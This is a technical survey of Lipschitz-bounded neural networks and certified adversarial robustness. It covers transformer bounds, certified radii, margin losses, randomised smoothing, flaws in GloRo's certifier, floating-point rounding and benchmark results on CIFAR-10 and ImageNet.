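- Each of the 24 residual connections in the larger model takes a weighted average like the one Cisse and colleagues use, here 23/24 of its input plus 1/24 of the block's output.
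- After every training step, the program limits the norm of each weight matrix to a chosen maximum. One method, the soft cap, replaces every singular value s with s − αs³ and then adds α times the cube of the result. With α = 0.1, this lowers 1 to 0.973 and leaves 0.1 almost unchanged.

They measure each token by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries and a sequence by the largest RMS among its tokens. All their bounds use this norm.

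Their small model has 2 million parameters and predicts Shakespeare's text character by character. With a bound below 2, it reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a published baseline, though the baseline used a different optimiser and may not have been well tuned. The larger models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token of internet text:

| Model | Largest weight norm allowed | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation seen |
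|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | no limit | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
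| LipsFormer components | no limit | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |

The model that matched the baseline used four times as much training data. The LipsFormer bound is also doubtful, because Newhouse and colleagues set n to 128, the size of an attention head, but n is the number of tokens in the theorem of Qi and colleagues. The bound therefore doesn't cover sequences longer than 128 tokens.

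The bound for the MLP blocks, which are two linear layers with a GELU between them, contains a smaller error. Newhouse and colleagues divide the GELU by 1.1289 to make it 1-Lipschitz, but then divide the block's bound by 1.1289 again. If their code does the same, the correct bound is up to 10.6 rather than 10. Their spectral normalisation also uses only two steps of power iteration, so the weight norms can exceed the chosen limit.

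### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ means

The bound becomes extremely large because attention's Lipschitz bound depends on the size of its inputs, and without layer normalisation the limit on that size has to come from the earlier layers. With weight norms of 16, an MLP block can enlarge its input about 227 times. Even after averaging, each MLP residual connection can raise the limit on activation size about tenfold, so 12 of them can raise it to 10¹². Each attention bound multiplies two such limits together. Multiplying the bounds across layers adds their exponents, so the exponent of the final bound grows roughly with the square of the depth.

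The bound of 10²⁶⁴ doesn't show that the trained network is sensitive, because the true constant could be hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the network's largest activation was 160, far below the sizes the proof allows for. A single batch can't establish that the constant is that much smaller, though, for the same reason that sampled Jacobian norms can't.

The bound is too large to give a useful guarantee. If the leading score were ahead by 10, the certified radius would be about 10⁻²⁶³, far below the smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The model with a bound of 10 has a meaningful guarantee, but its accuracy is little more than half the baseline's. This loss of accuracy is specific to this architecture, training budget and method of proof, and a tighter way of bounding the same networks might reduce it.

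### Stable training and certificates

The benefits for training don't depend on a tight Lipschitz bound. The modified architecture diverged when Newhouse and colleagues trained it without weight limits, but with limits it trained stably without layer normalisation, even where the proved bound was extremely large. For stable training, it's enough that activations and gradients stay moderate on the data the network processes.

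A certificate needs a bound that is small compared with the gaps between output scores. An RMS bound limits the typical change across all the scores, but most of that change could fall on one score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single score can move by up to √50,000, or about 224, times the RMS change. A bound of 10 in the RMS norm therefore guarantees a bound of only about 2,240 for any single score.

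Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness only by attacking small, fully connected image classifiers. Two classifiers had the same clean accuracy, 45%, but Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and about 7,600. The one with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly as the attacks grew stronger. This is encouraging for weight caps, but it isn't evidence about certified transformers.

Vision transformers seem better suited to certificates than language models, because every image gives the same number of tokens and the factor of √n is fixed. Dividing an attention layer by its bound would make it 1-Lipschitz, but would also weaken its response to changes in the input. When V is the identity and all the tokens are equal, the layer's Jacobian has norm 1, so after dividing by the bound of 39 from the earlier example, the layer would pass on at most 1/39 of any small change to those tokens. The 1-Lipschitz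 convolutions of the previous section avoid this loss, which gives them a considerable advantage at any given radius.

### Certifying text under edit distance

For a language model, a small radius around a text's embedding may contain no other text. People change text by adding, removing or replacing characters. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of such changes needed to turn one text into another, so "cat" and "carts" are 2 apart. No vector norm on the positions matches this distance, because inserting one letter at the start of a sentence shifts everything after it and makes the two texts differ at nearly every position.

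The Lipschitz condition needs only a distance between inputs, so it also applies to text under edit distance. If one edit can change the leading class's advantage by at most 1, a class that leads by 2.5 still leads after any two edits. Convolutions suit this distance well. If a classifier applies the same function to every window of five characters and adds up the results, replacing a character alters at most five windows, and inserting one shifts the later windows without changing their contents.

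Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, compute Lipschitz constants of convolutional text classifiers with respect to Levenshtein distance and use them to train 1-Lipschitz classifiers. A single forward pass then gives the certified radius, which is about 10,000 times faster than earlier verification methods. On AG-News, a collection of news articles in four equally common classes, their method, LipsLev, verified 38.80% of the test texts at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. These results are modest, because a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 25% at every distance, and only the distance 1 result exceeds that.

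*CERT-ED* (2024) classifies randomly shortened copies of a text and certifies the combined prediction, without needing a Lipschitz constant for the network. The certificate relies on the fact that an edit has no effect on copies that are missing the edited part. In its analysis, the worst attack uses only substitutions. The method works with an existing classifier but must run it on many copies of each text, whereas LipsLev needs one pass.

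## Certifying predictions against adversarial perturbations

A Lipschitz bound and the margin (the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores) together give a certificate, a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the predicted class.

### The certified radius

Suppose L is a Euclidean Lipschitz bound for a classifier's scores. A perturbation of length r changes the winning score by a and a rival's score by b. The whole list of scores moves by at most Lr, so

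a² + b² ≤ L²r².

The winner's lead over that rival shrinks by at most |a| + |b|. Under this limit, the sum is largest when |a| and |b| are equal, and it is then √2 · Lr. The prediction cannot change while √2 · Lr is smaller than the margin, which gives

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama prove this formula in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is about 0.49. Once L is known, the calculation needs only the scores from one forward pass.

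A loose bound gives a correct but useless certificate. The product bound for Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer MNIST network was 4.5 million, so even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of only about 0.0000016. Changing one pixel by a single step on the usual 256-level scale perturbs the image by about 0.004, which is some 2,500 times the radius, so the certificate covers no other image in that format.

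A large margin doesn't certify a prediction if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 classifier around a CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

The formula can be improved if the last layer is linear. Let w_y and w_j be the rows of its weight matrix for the predicted class and a rival, and let L′ be a Lipschitz bound for the layers before it. The lead over class j then changes at a rate of at most L′ · ‖w_y − w_j‖, so the certified radius is the smallest value of

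(lead over class j) / (L′ · ‖w_y − w_j‖), over all rivals j.

This never gives a smaller certified radius than using the last layer's spectral norm, and it gives a much larger one when two rows are similar. With rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the radius is 20 times larger, because most changes to the layer's input raise or lower both scores together.

### Stable predictions and correct predictions

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports an example from a classifier for particle-physics data. At the chosen radius, exact-arithmetic certificates covered 82.9% of the test inputs, but the classifier was right on only 71.9% of the full test set. Predictions were both correct and certified for 62.7% of the inputs, so about a fifth had a wrong answer with a certificate.

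Certified robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. A classifier that predicts the same class for every input has an infinite certified radius everywhere, but its certified robust accuracy is only the share of test inputs that belong to that class.

The true robust accuracy may be higher than the certified accuracy, since a prediction can be stable without a proof. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every successful attack shows that a prediction is not stable.

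### Training for large margins

Certifying a prediction at radius ε requires a margin above √2 · Lε, the target margin. Ordinary cross-entropy loss doesn't use this target. It converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax and penalises a low probability for the true class. Alternative losses differ mainly in which inputs keep producing a gradient and how strong that gradient is.

The hinge loss is the amount by which the true class's margin falls short of the target, or zero if the margin meets it. Its gradient raises the true class's score and lowers the highest rival's at a constant rate until the margin reaches the target, after which the gradient is zero.

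*Lipschitz-Margin Training* instead adds √2 · Lε to every score except the true class's and then applies cross-entropy. If p is the true class's probability after this change, the gradient on its score has size 1 − p. An input whose original margin is exactly √2 · Lε therefore gets as large a gradient as a tied input would under ordinary cross-entropy. When L depends on trainable weights, the gradient with respect to L is √2 · ε(1 − p), so the inputs furthest below the required margin also contribute most to reducing L. Estimating L adds about as much computation as one more image in each batch. Setting ε too high makes a constant function the best solution.

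The version of the loss that Prach and Lampert used with AOL layers subtracts an offset m from the true class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature t. It then applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. Multiplying by t cancels the effect of the division on the gradient's scale, so the temperature changes only how abruptly the gradient fades around the target. As t approaches zero, the loss approaches the hinge loss. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified robust accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy more.

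*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, introduced GloRo, which adds an extra class for abstaining. This class's score is the runner-up's score plus the target margin, so it is the highest score unless the prediction is certified at ε. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the abstention class. The probability of abstaining adds to the gradients that lower the runner-up's score and, if L is trainable, L itself. If the prediction is wrong and the true class is the runner-up, this term weakens the gradient that raises the true class's score.

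The table gives the size of the gradient on the true class's score for two classes with L = 1 and ε = 0.5, where the target margin is about 0.71.

| Loss | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.7 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Offset 0.71, temperature 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| GloRo | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

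Two later losses, as Brau and colleagues describe them, redistribute this gradient. EMMA sets the offsets according to each input's current runner-up class, so the gradient acts mostly on the class that limits the radius instead of on all classes equally. Logit annealing reduces the gradient on inputs whose margins are already well above the target, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for inputs that don't yet have a certificate.

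Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama measured how much such training can help. On a small network for 28 × 28 images, it raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. Without this training, the smallest adversarial perturbations an attack could find were about 80 times as long as the certified radius. They estimated that looseness in the Lipschitz bound accounted for a factor of about 40 in this gap. With the training, the median ratio of perturbation length to certified radius was 1.72. The new median certified radius also exceeded 0.97, the median length of the perturbations that fooled the ordinary network.

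The result was weaker on a 16-layer residual network for photographs of house numbers, with a median certified radius of only 0.029. The other penalties tested, including the spectral-norm and Parseval penalties, could not certify even that much, because they don't enlarge margins and don't stop batch normalisation from undoing the limits on the weights.

### Other defences

| Defence | Guarantee | Work for each prediction |
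|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | one forward pass |
| Formal verification | certain | a separate proof for each input, longer for larger networks |
| Randomised smoothing | holds with a chosen probability | many forward passes on noisy copies |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | certain | one forward pass |

Adversarial training perturbs each training input with an attack and trains the network on the result. It works with any architecture, but an attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the training loss can be lower than the worst-case loss. Evaluating robustness with attacks has the same weakness, and Brau and colleagues note that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that looked effective against earlier ones.

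Formal verification analyses a trained network around one input but doesn't make the network more robust. A complete verifier either proves that the prediction is stable or returns a counterexample, but this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Faster verifiers solve an easier problem and sometimes return "unknown". Verification can give a sharper answer than a global Lipschitz bound because it uses the activation patterns near the input.

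The strength of the guarantee also depends on the norm. The median Euclidean radius of 1.02 in the test above guarantees a radius of only 0.036 in the ℓ∞ norm. As *Lipschitz-Margin Training* acknowledges, Kolter and Wong had certified more than 94% of examples at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 with the same architecture, using a method that was designed for that norm and requires much more computation.

### Gaussian smoothing produces a Lipschitz function

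Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that the base classifier chooses most often. The base classifier can be any model, even one with no finite Lipschitz constant. The smoothed scores still satisfy a Lipschitz bound, because averaging over noise removes sudden jumps.

Let f be 1 where the base classifier chooses class A and 0 elsewhere. Let p(x) be the average of f after adding noise with standard deviation σ to x. If x moves in some direction, p changes at the rate

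(1/σ) · average of f · z,

where z is the noise in that direction divided by σ. For a given p, this average is largest when f equals 1 exactly where z is highest, on one side of a flat boundary. The maximum is φ(Ψ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density and Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function. The slope of p is therefore at most φ(Ψ⁻¹(p))/σ. The slope of Ψ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Ψ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the score Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ.

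A one-dimensional classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at x = 0 reaches this limit. Its smoothed probability is Ψ(x/σ), so the transformed score is x/σ, which has slope 1/σ.

Brau and colleagues use this result to derive the standard certificate for smoothing. The lead of one transformed score over another changes at a rate of at most 2/σ. If the two leading classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified radius is

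(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.64.

In practice, the probabilities are estimates from samples, so the guarantee is probabilistic and takes a lot of computation. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100 noisy copies of an input receive the same class. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. Raising the radius to 1.9 at the same confidence takes about 100,000 copies, all with the same class. A Lipschitz-bounded network can certify a prediction in one pass, but only if its designers built or trained it for that purpose.

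### Checking a certificate

The formula for the radius is short, but an error in any of its inputs can make the certificate false. The following checks cover the most likely errors:

1. Match the norms. The radius uses the norm that measures input changes, while the factor √2 depends on the norm that measures score changes. It becomes 2 if the bound measures score changes in the ℓ∞ norm and 1 if it uses ℓ1.
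2. Include input rescaling. Many classifiers divide each pixel value by a standard deviation before the first layer. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 4, so a radius of 0.4 in rescaled units is only 0.1 in the original ones. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, the smallest one gives a safe conversion.
3. Check the padding and stride. A norm computed for a convolution with circular padding may be too small for the same kernel with zero padding.
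4. Bound every layer's norm from above. If power iteration underestimates the norms of ten layers by 10% each, their product is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its correct value. The reported radius is then about 2.9 times too large, so a radius of 0.5 should be 0.17.
5. Allow for rounding, both in the program that computes the certificate and in the network itself.
6. Attack the model within its certified radii. A single success proves that something is wrong, although a failed attack doesn't prove that the certificates are valid.

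Gram iteration satisfies the fourth check because it approaches the norm from above. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* instead gives a formula for how far power iteration may still be from the true norm. For a single random starting vector, the formula is guaranteed to hold with only about 20% probability. Taking the largest result from 128 starting vectors reduces the chance of failure to less than one in a trillion.

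### Flaws in GloRo's reference implementation

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe three ways to obtain false certificates from GloRo's published code.

The first comes from power iteration, which rescales its vector to length 1 at every step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divides by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. In a layer with very small weights, 10⁻⁹ can be larger than the length, so the vector shrinks and the estimated norm is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code returns about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶.

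To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. In a ReLU network, these changes cancel, so the scores stay essentially unchanged. GloRo's code then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the test images the code had certified.

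The second flaw is that the code leaves out every class tied with the predicted class when it computes the abstention score, rather than only the predicted class. If all the scores are equal, no classes remain and the code certifies the prediction at any radius. Such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary, so its certified radius should be zero. Tobler and colleagues found inputs of this kind for their MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 models by using gradient descent to bring all the scores to zero.

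The third flaw is a rounding error. When weights are about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest size that 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent at full precision, the code computes a Lipschitz bound of exactly zero and therefore certifies every prediction at every radius.

Two simple tests would expose the first two flaws. One checks that a ReLU network's certificates do not change when a constant factor is moved from one layer to the next, and the other checks that tied scores never receive a positive radius.

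### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a formal specification. Their specification covers the whole calculation. It requires that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, then any input that produces those scores has the same predicted class as every input within ε of it.

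The program computes with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. It bounds each layer's norm with Gram iteration. To keep the fractions from becoming too long, it cuts them to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. Its square-root routine never returns a value below the true root. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

These precautions barely changed the results. On an MNIST classifier trained with GloRo's method, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, while GloRo's code certified 95.76%. Attacks failed on about 97.5% of the images, so the verified program missed stable predictions on at most 1.7% of them. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but the program then needed only about 8 milliseconds per prediction.

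The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its specification also assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers, which no deployed network does.

### Rounding inside the network

A computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent, so a network's computed output changes in small jumps. Two inputs can be extremely close and still fall on opposite sides of a jump. As Murray points out, the network as executed is therefore not a Lipschitz function, and using a larger constant cannot make the certificate valid.

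Murray searched for false certificates from the verified program on its three image classifiers. In 32-bit arithmetic, he found them at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. A separate search at the standard radii found none for the 32-bit models, but it covered only ordinary test images and perturbed images with 8-bit pixel values.

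Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and cancelled it with the output layer's biases. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect on the scores, and it doesn't change the Lipschitz bound. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes part of the small differences that determine the prediction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same change to the CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

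Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz bound for the exact network and adds separate allowances for rounding. A prediction receives a certificate only if, for every rival class,

computed lead − Lε − (E₀ + E_ε) > 0.

Here L bounds how fast the lead itself can change, so the formula needs no √2. E₀ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and E_ε bounds it at every input within ε. The proof uses E₀ to bound the exact lead from the computed one, L to bound the exact lead at the perturbed input, and E_ε to bound the computed lead there. The method finds E₀ and E_ε by tracking rounding errors through the network. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by about its spectral norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it processes. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the number format.

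The table shows the effect on certified robust accuracy. The last column also uses measurements from running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic, which often show that the worst-case allowances are larger than necessary.

| Data | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
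| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the length of its image vectors relative to the certified radius, a ratio of 207 compared with 35 for EMNIST. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the Lipschitz term grows only with the radius. The network's size doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST classifier has the same hidden layers.

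The method rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing on the altered models at the standard radii. It also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a bound on the rounding error, which cut the calculation for CIFAR-10 from many hours to 19.5 seconds. The Rocq proof assistant checked the theory, but the Python program that implements it has not been formally verified.

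Murray's method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Its error bounds become useless once a layer has about 2,000 inputs, because the possible rounding error is then as large as the signal. Rounding error matters for LipNeXt because it gets part of its speed from low-precision arithmetic. Brau and colleagues note that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Recomputing the norms of the finished weights in higher precision would show whether the matrices are still orthogonal, but it would not bound the rounding errors that occur when the network runs. Murray's analysis does not yet apply to LipNeXt because it covers only fully connected networks.

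## Certified accuracy reached, and what the constraint costs

The largest CIFAR-10 network that Hu and colleagues trained classifies 92.7% of test images correctly and certifies 81.7% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The corresponding figures for their best ImageNet network are 57.0% and 41.2%. This radius is small, equivalent on a CIFAR-10 image to changing a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a step each.

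### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built BRONet from BRO layers and trained it with logit annealing. LipNeXt followed in 2026. The tables give results from the two papers as percentages of the test set. Some networks were also trained on images from a diffusion model, which generates them from random noise.

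| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021, history) | 21M | none | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL Large (2022, history) | 136M | none | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68M | none | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | none | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | none | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
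| BRONet | 68M | 4M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The ImageNet table includes LiResNet, an earlier residual network that estimates its layer norms by power iteration. LipNeXt has a separate network for each radius.

| ImageNet network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean | Certified |
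|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (history) | 51M | none | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86M | none | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86M | 2M | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | none | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | none | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet (history) | 51M | none | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | none | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | none | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

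Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads on ImageNet by 3 points at the smaller radius and 8 points at radius 1. The 3-point lead is over BRONet trained without generated images. When trained with them, BRONet is only 0.5 points behind, at less than a twentieth of LipNeXt's size. Lai and colleagues report no result at radius 1, so the 8-point lead is that of a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt over a network with 51 million parameters.

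The same radius is a much weaker requirement on a larger image. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the usual ImageNet size, a radius of 1 allows every value to change by about 0.66 of a step on the 0–255 scale, nearly the same as a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10. By that measure, the 81.7% on CIFAR-10 should be compared with the 22.4% on ImageNet.

### Smoothed and attacked classifiers

At radius 1 on ImageNet, randomised smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy than these networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 37% of test images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 54% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by removing the added noise with a pretrained diffusion model before applying a pretrained classifier.

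These percentages differ in meaning from LipNeXt's 22.4% because they describe a smoothed classifier with probabilistic certificates. Hu and colleagues note that most smoothing studies test at most 1,000 images, since each image needs thousands of forward passes. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on 54% is about 1.6 points, so it cannot explain a 30-point gap. The pretrained parts were trained on more data than LipNeXt was, which may account for some of the gap.

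Newer smoothing methods reduce the computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports almost ten times faster certification. But the scores in its tables are for ℓ1 radii, and on CIFAR-10 an ℓ1 radius of 1 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.018.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried against it. The CIFAR-10 record that Brau and colleagues cite is 74%, from a network adversarially trained with 300 million generated images. That figure is for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, which can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times LipNeXt's radius. LipNeXt's 81.7% therefore does not show that certified networks have overtaken uncertified ones.

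A certified figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an empirical figure is an upper bound. The difference between them is informative only when both describe the same network, in the same norm and at the same radius. For the verified MNIST certifier in the previous section, that difference was under 2 points.

### The case that norm limits restrict a network

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that controlling the product bound restricts what a ReLU network can compute. Their proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and a measure of how much a function bends along a straight line, which they call intrinsic variability. This measure is the sum of all the changes in slope and the absolute slopes at the two far ends.

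Suppose we add the sizes of all of a function's slope changes to the sizes of its slopes at the two ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 at zero and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4. A straight line with slope s has a total of 2|s|. Applying a ReLU never increases the total, and the total for a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their totals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU network with product bound k therefore has a total of at most 2k, so |x| needs a product bound of at least 2, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. A zigzag with ten corners and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 22, so it needs a product bound of at least 11.

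Their experiments support this. The researchers trained MNIST networks with 500 hidden units and a penalty on the product bound. Increasing the penalty at first enlarged the certified region, but further increases reduced clean accuracy without certifying any more images. The same happened on the training images, which points to underfitting. Adding layers helped little.

Huster and colleagues add that the limit extends to the Euclidean norm because a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its ℓ∞ norm. That inequality is false for the column (1, 1), whose spectral norm is √2 and whose ℓ∞ norm is 1. Even if it were true, the networks with a Euclidean bound of k would include all those with an ℓ∞ bound of k, and a limit on the smaller family would not apply to the larger one. Anil and colleagues' theorem on gradient-preserving ReLU networks does establish a Euclidean limit.

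Both limits apply to plain stacks of norm-limited ReLU layers, which all the recent networks in the tables avoid.

### Accurate and robust classifiers can exist

If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, no classifier can be correct and robust at radius ε on both. But Huster and colleagues prove that if differently labelled examples are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies all of them correctly and certifies them up to radius c/2. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Half of that distance is 2.29, about 16 times a radius of 36/255.

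In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, while the usual perturbation radius is 0.031. Suppose a classifier picks the class nearest to its input. The distance to each class is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, so if the classes are at least 2r apart, the prediction is correct for every input less than r from its own class. From this separation, Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in practice comes from training methods and poor generalisation.

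This classifier needs the distance to every possible image of each class, but a learner has only 50,000 examples. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a similar existence result for neural networks, which also concerns only the training set. Separation means that the data do not force a trade-off, but it does not establish that anyone can learn a robust classifier from the available data.

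Leino, Wang and Fredrikson argued in the paper that introduced GloRo that a global bound need not be more restrictive than a local one. They proved that if a classifier is robust at a set of points, there is another function that makes the same predictions at those points, and whose predictions there can be certified with a global Lipschitz constant.

A global Lipschitz constant of 1 does not rule out any two-class decision boundary. For any two-class classifier, let F(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. F is 1-Lipschitz, gives the same predictions as the original classifier and certifies each input up to its full distance from the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have this property. However, training may fail to find F.

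### The loss sets the trade-off

In *Pay Attention to Your Loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) concluded that a 1-Lipschitz network can be as accurate as an unconstrained one, because dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves its predictions unchanged. Whether training favours accuracy or large margins then depends on settings of the loss, such as its temperature and offset.

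Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested this on one 1-Lipschitz architecture. Their loss divides the scores by the scores' standard deviation plus a number t, then applies cross-entropy with an offset. When t is 0, multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change the loss, so training does not favor larger margins. When t is 0.1, the loss penalizes small scores.

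| t | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The first row rules out the architecture as the cause of low clean accuracy. But no tested value of t gave good results on both measures. LipNeXt shows the same trade-off on ImageNet, where the two-billion-parameter design has 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. With current methods, the loss of clean accuracy comes from requiring a larger certified radius.

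Lai and colleagues still blame limited capacity. They bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels, by the Lipschitz constant times the average length of an image, divided by the margin used in the loss. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a CIFAR-10 image has an average length of about 29. The complexity of a loss that lies between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1, so their bound restricts a 1-Lipschitz network only if the margin is above 29, far more than the 0.2 needed for certification at 36/255.

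Prach and Lampert's experiments also suggest that capacity is not the main limit on certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained a 1-Lipschitz fully connected network for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation (random crops, flips or other changes to the images). Its certified accuracy was almost perfect on the training images, even at radius 1, but much lower on test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the 50,000 training images robustly, but it failed to generalise.

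### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason why fitting data smoothly may require very large networks. Take n training examples with d inputs each and a model with p parameters. If the model fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level, then up to constants and logarithmic factors its Lipschitz constant is at least

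√(nd/p).

Roughly n parameters can be enough to fit n examples, but a Lipschitz constant of about 1 requires roughly nd.

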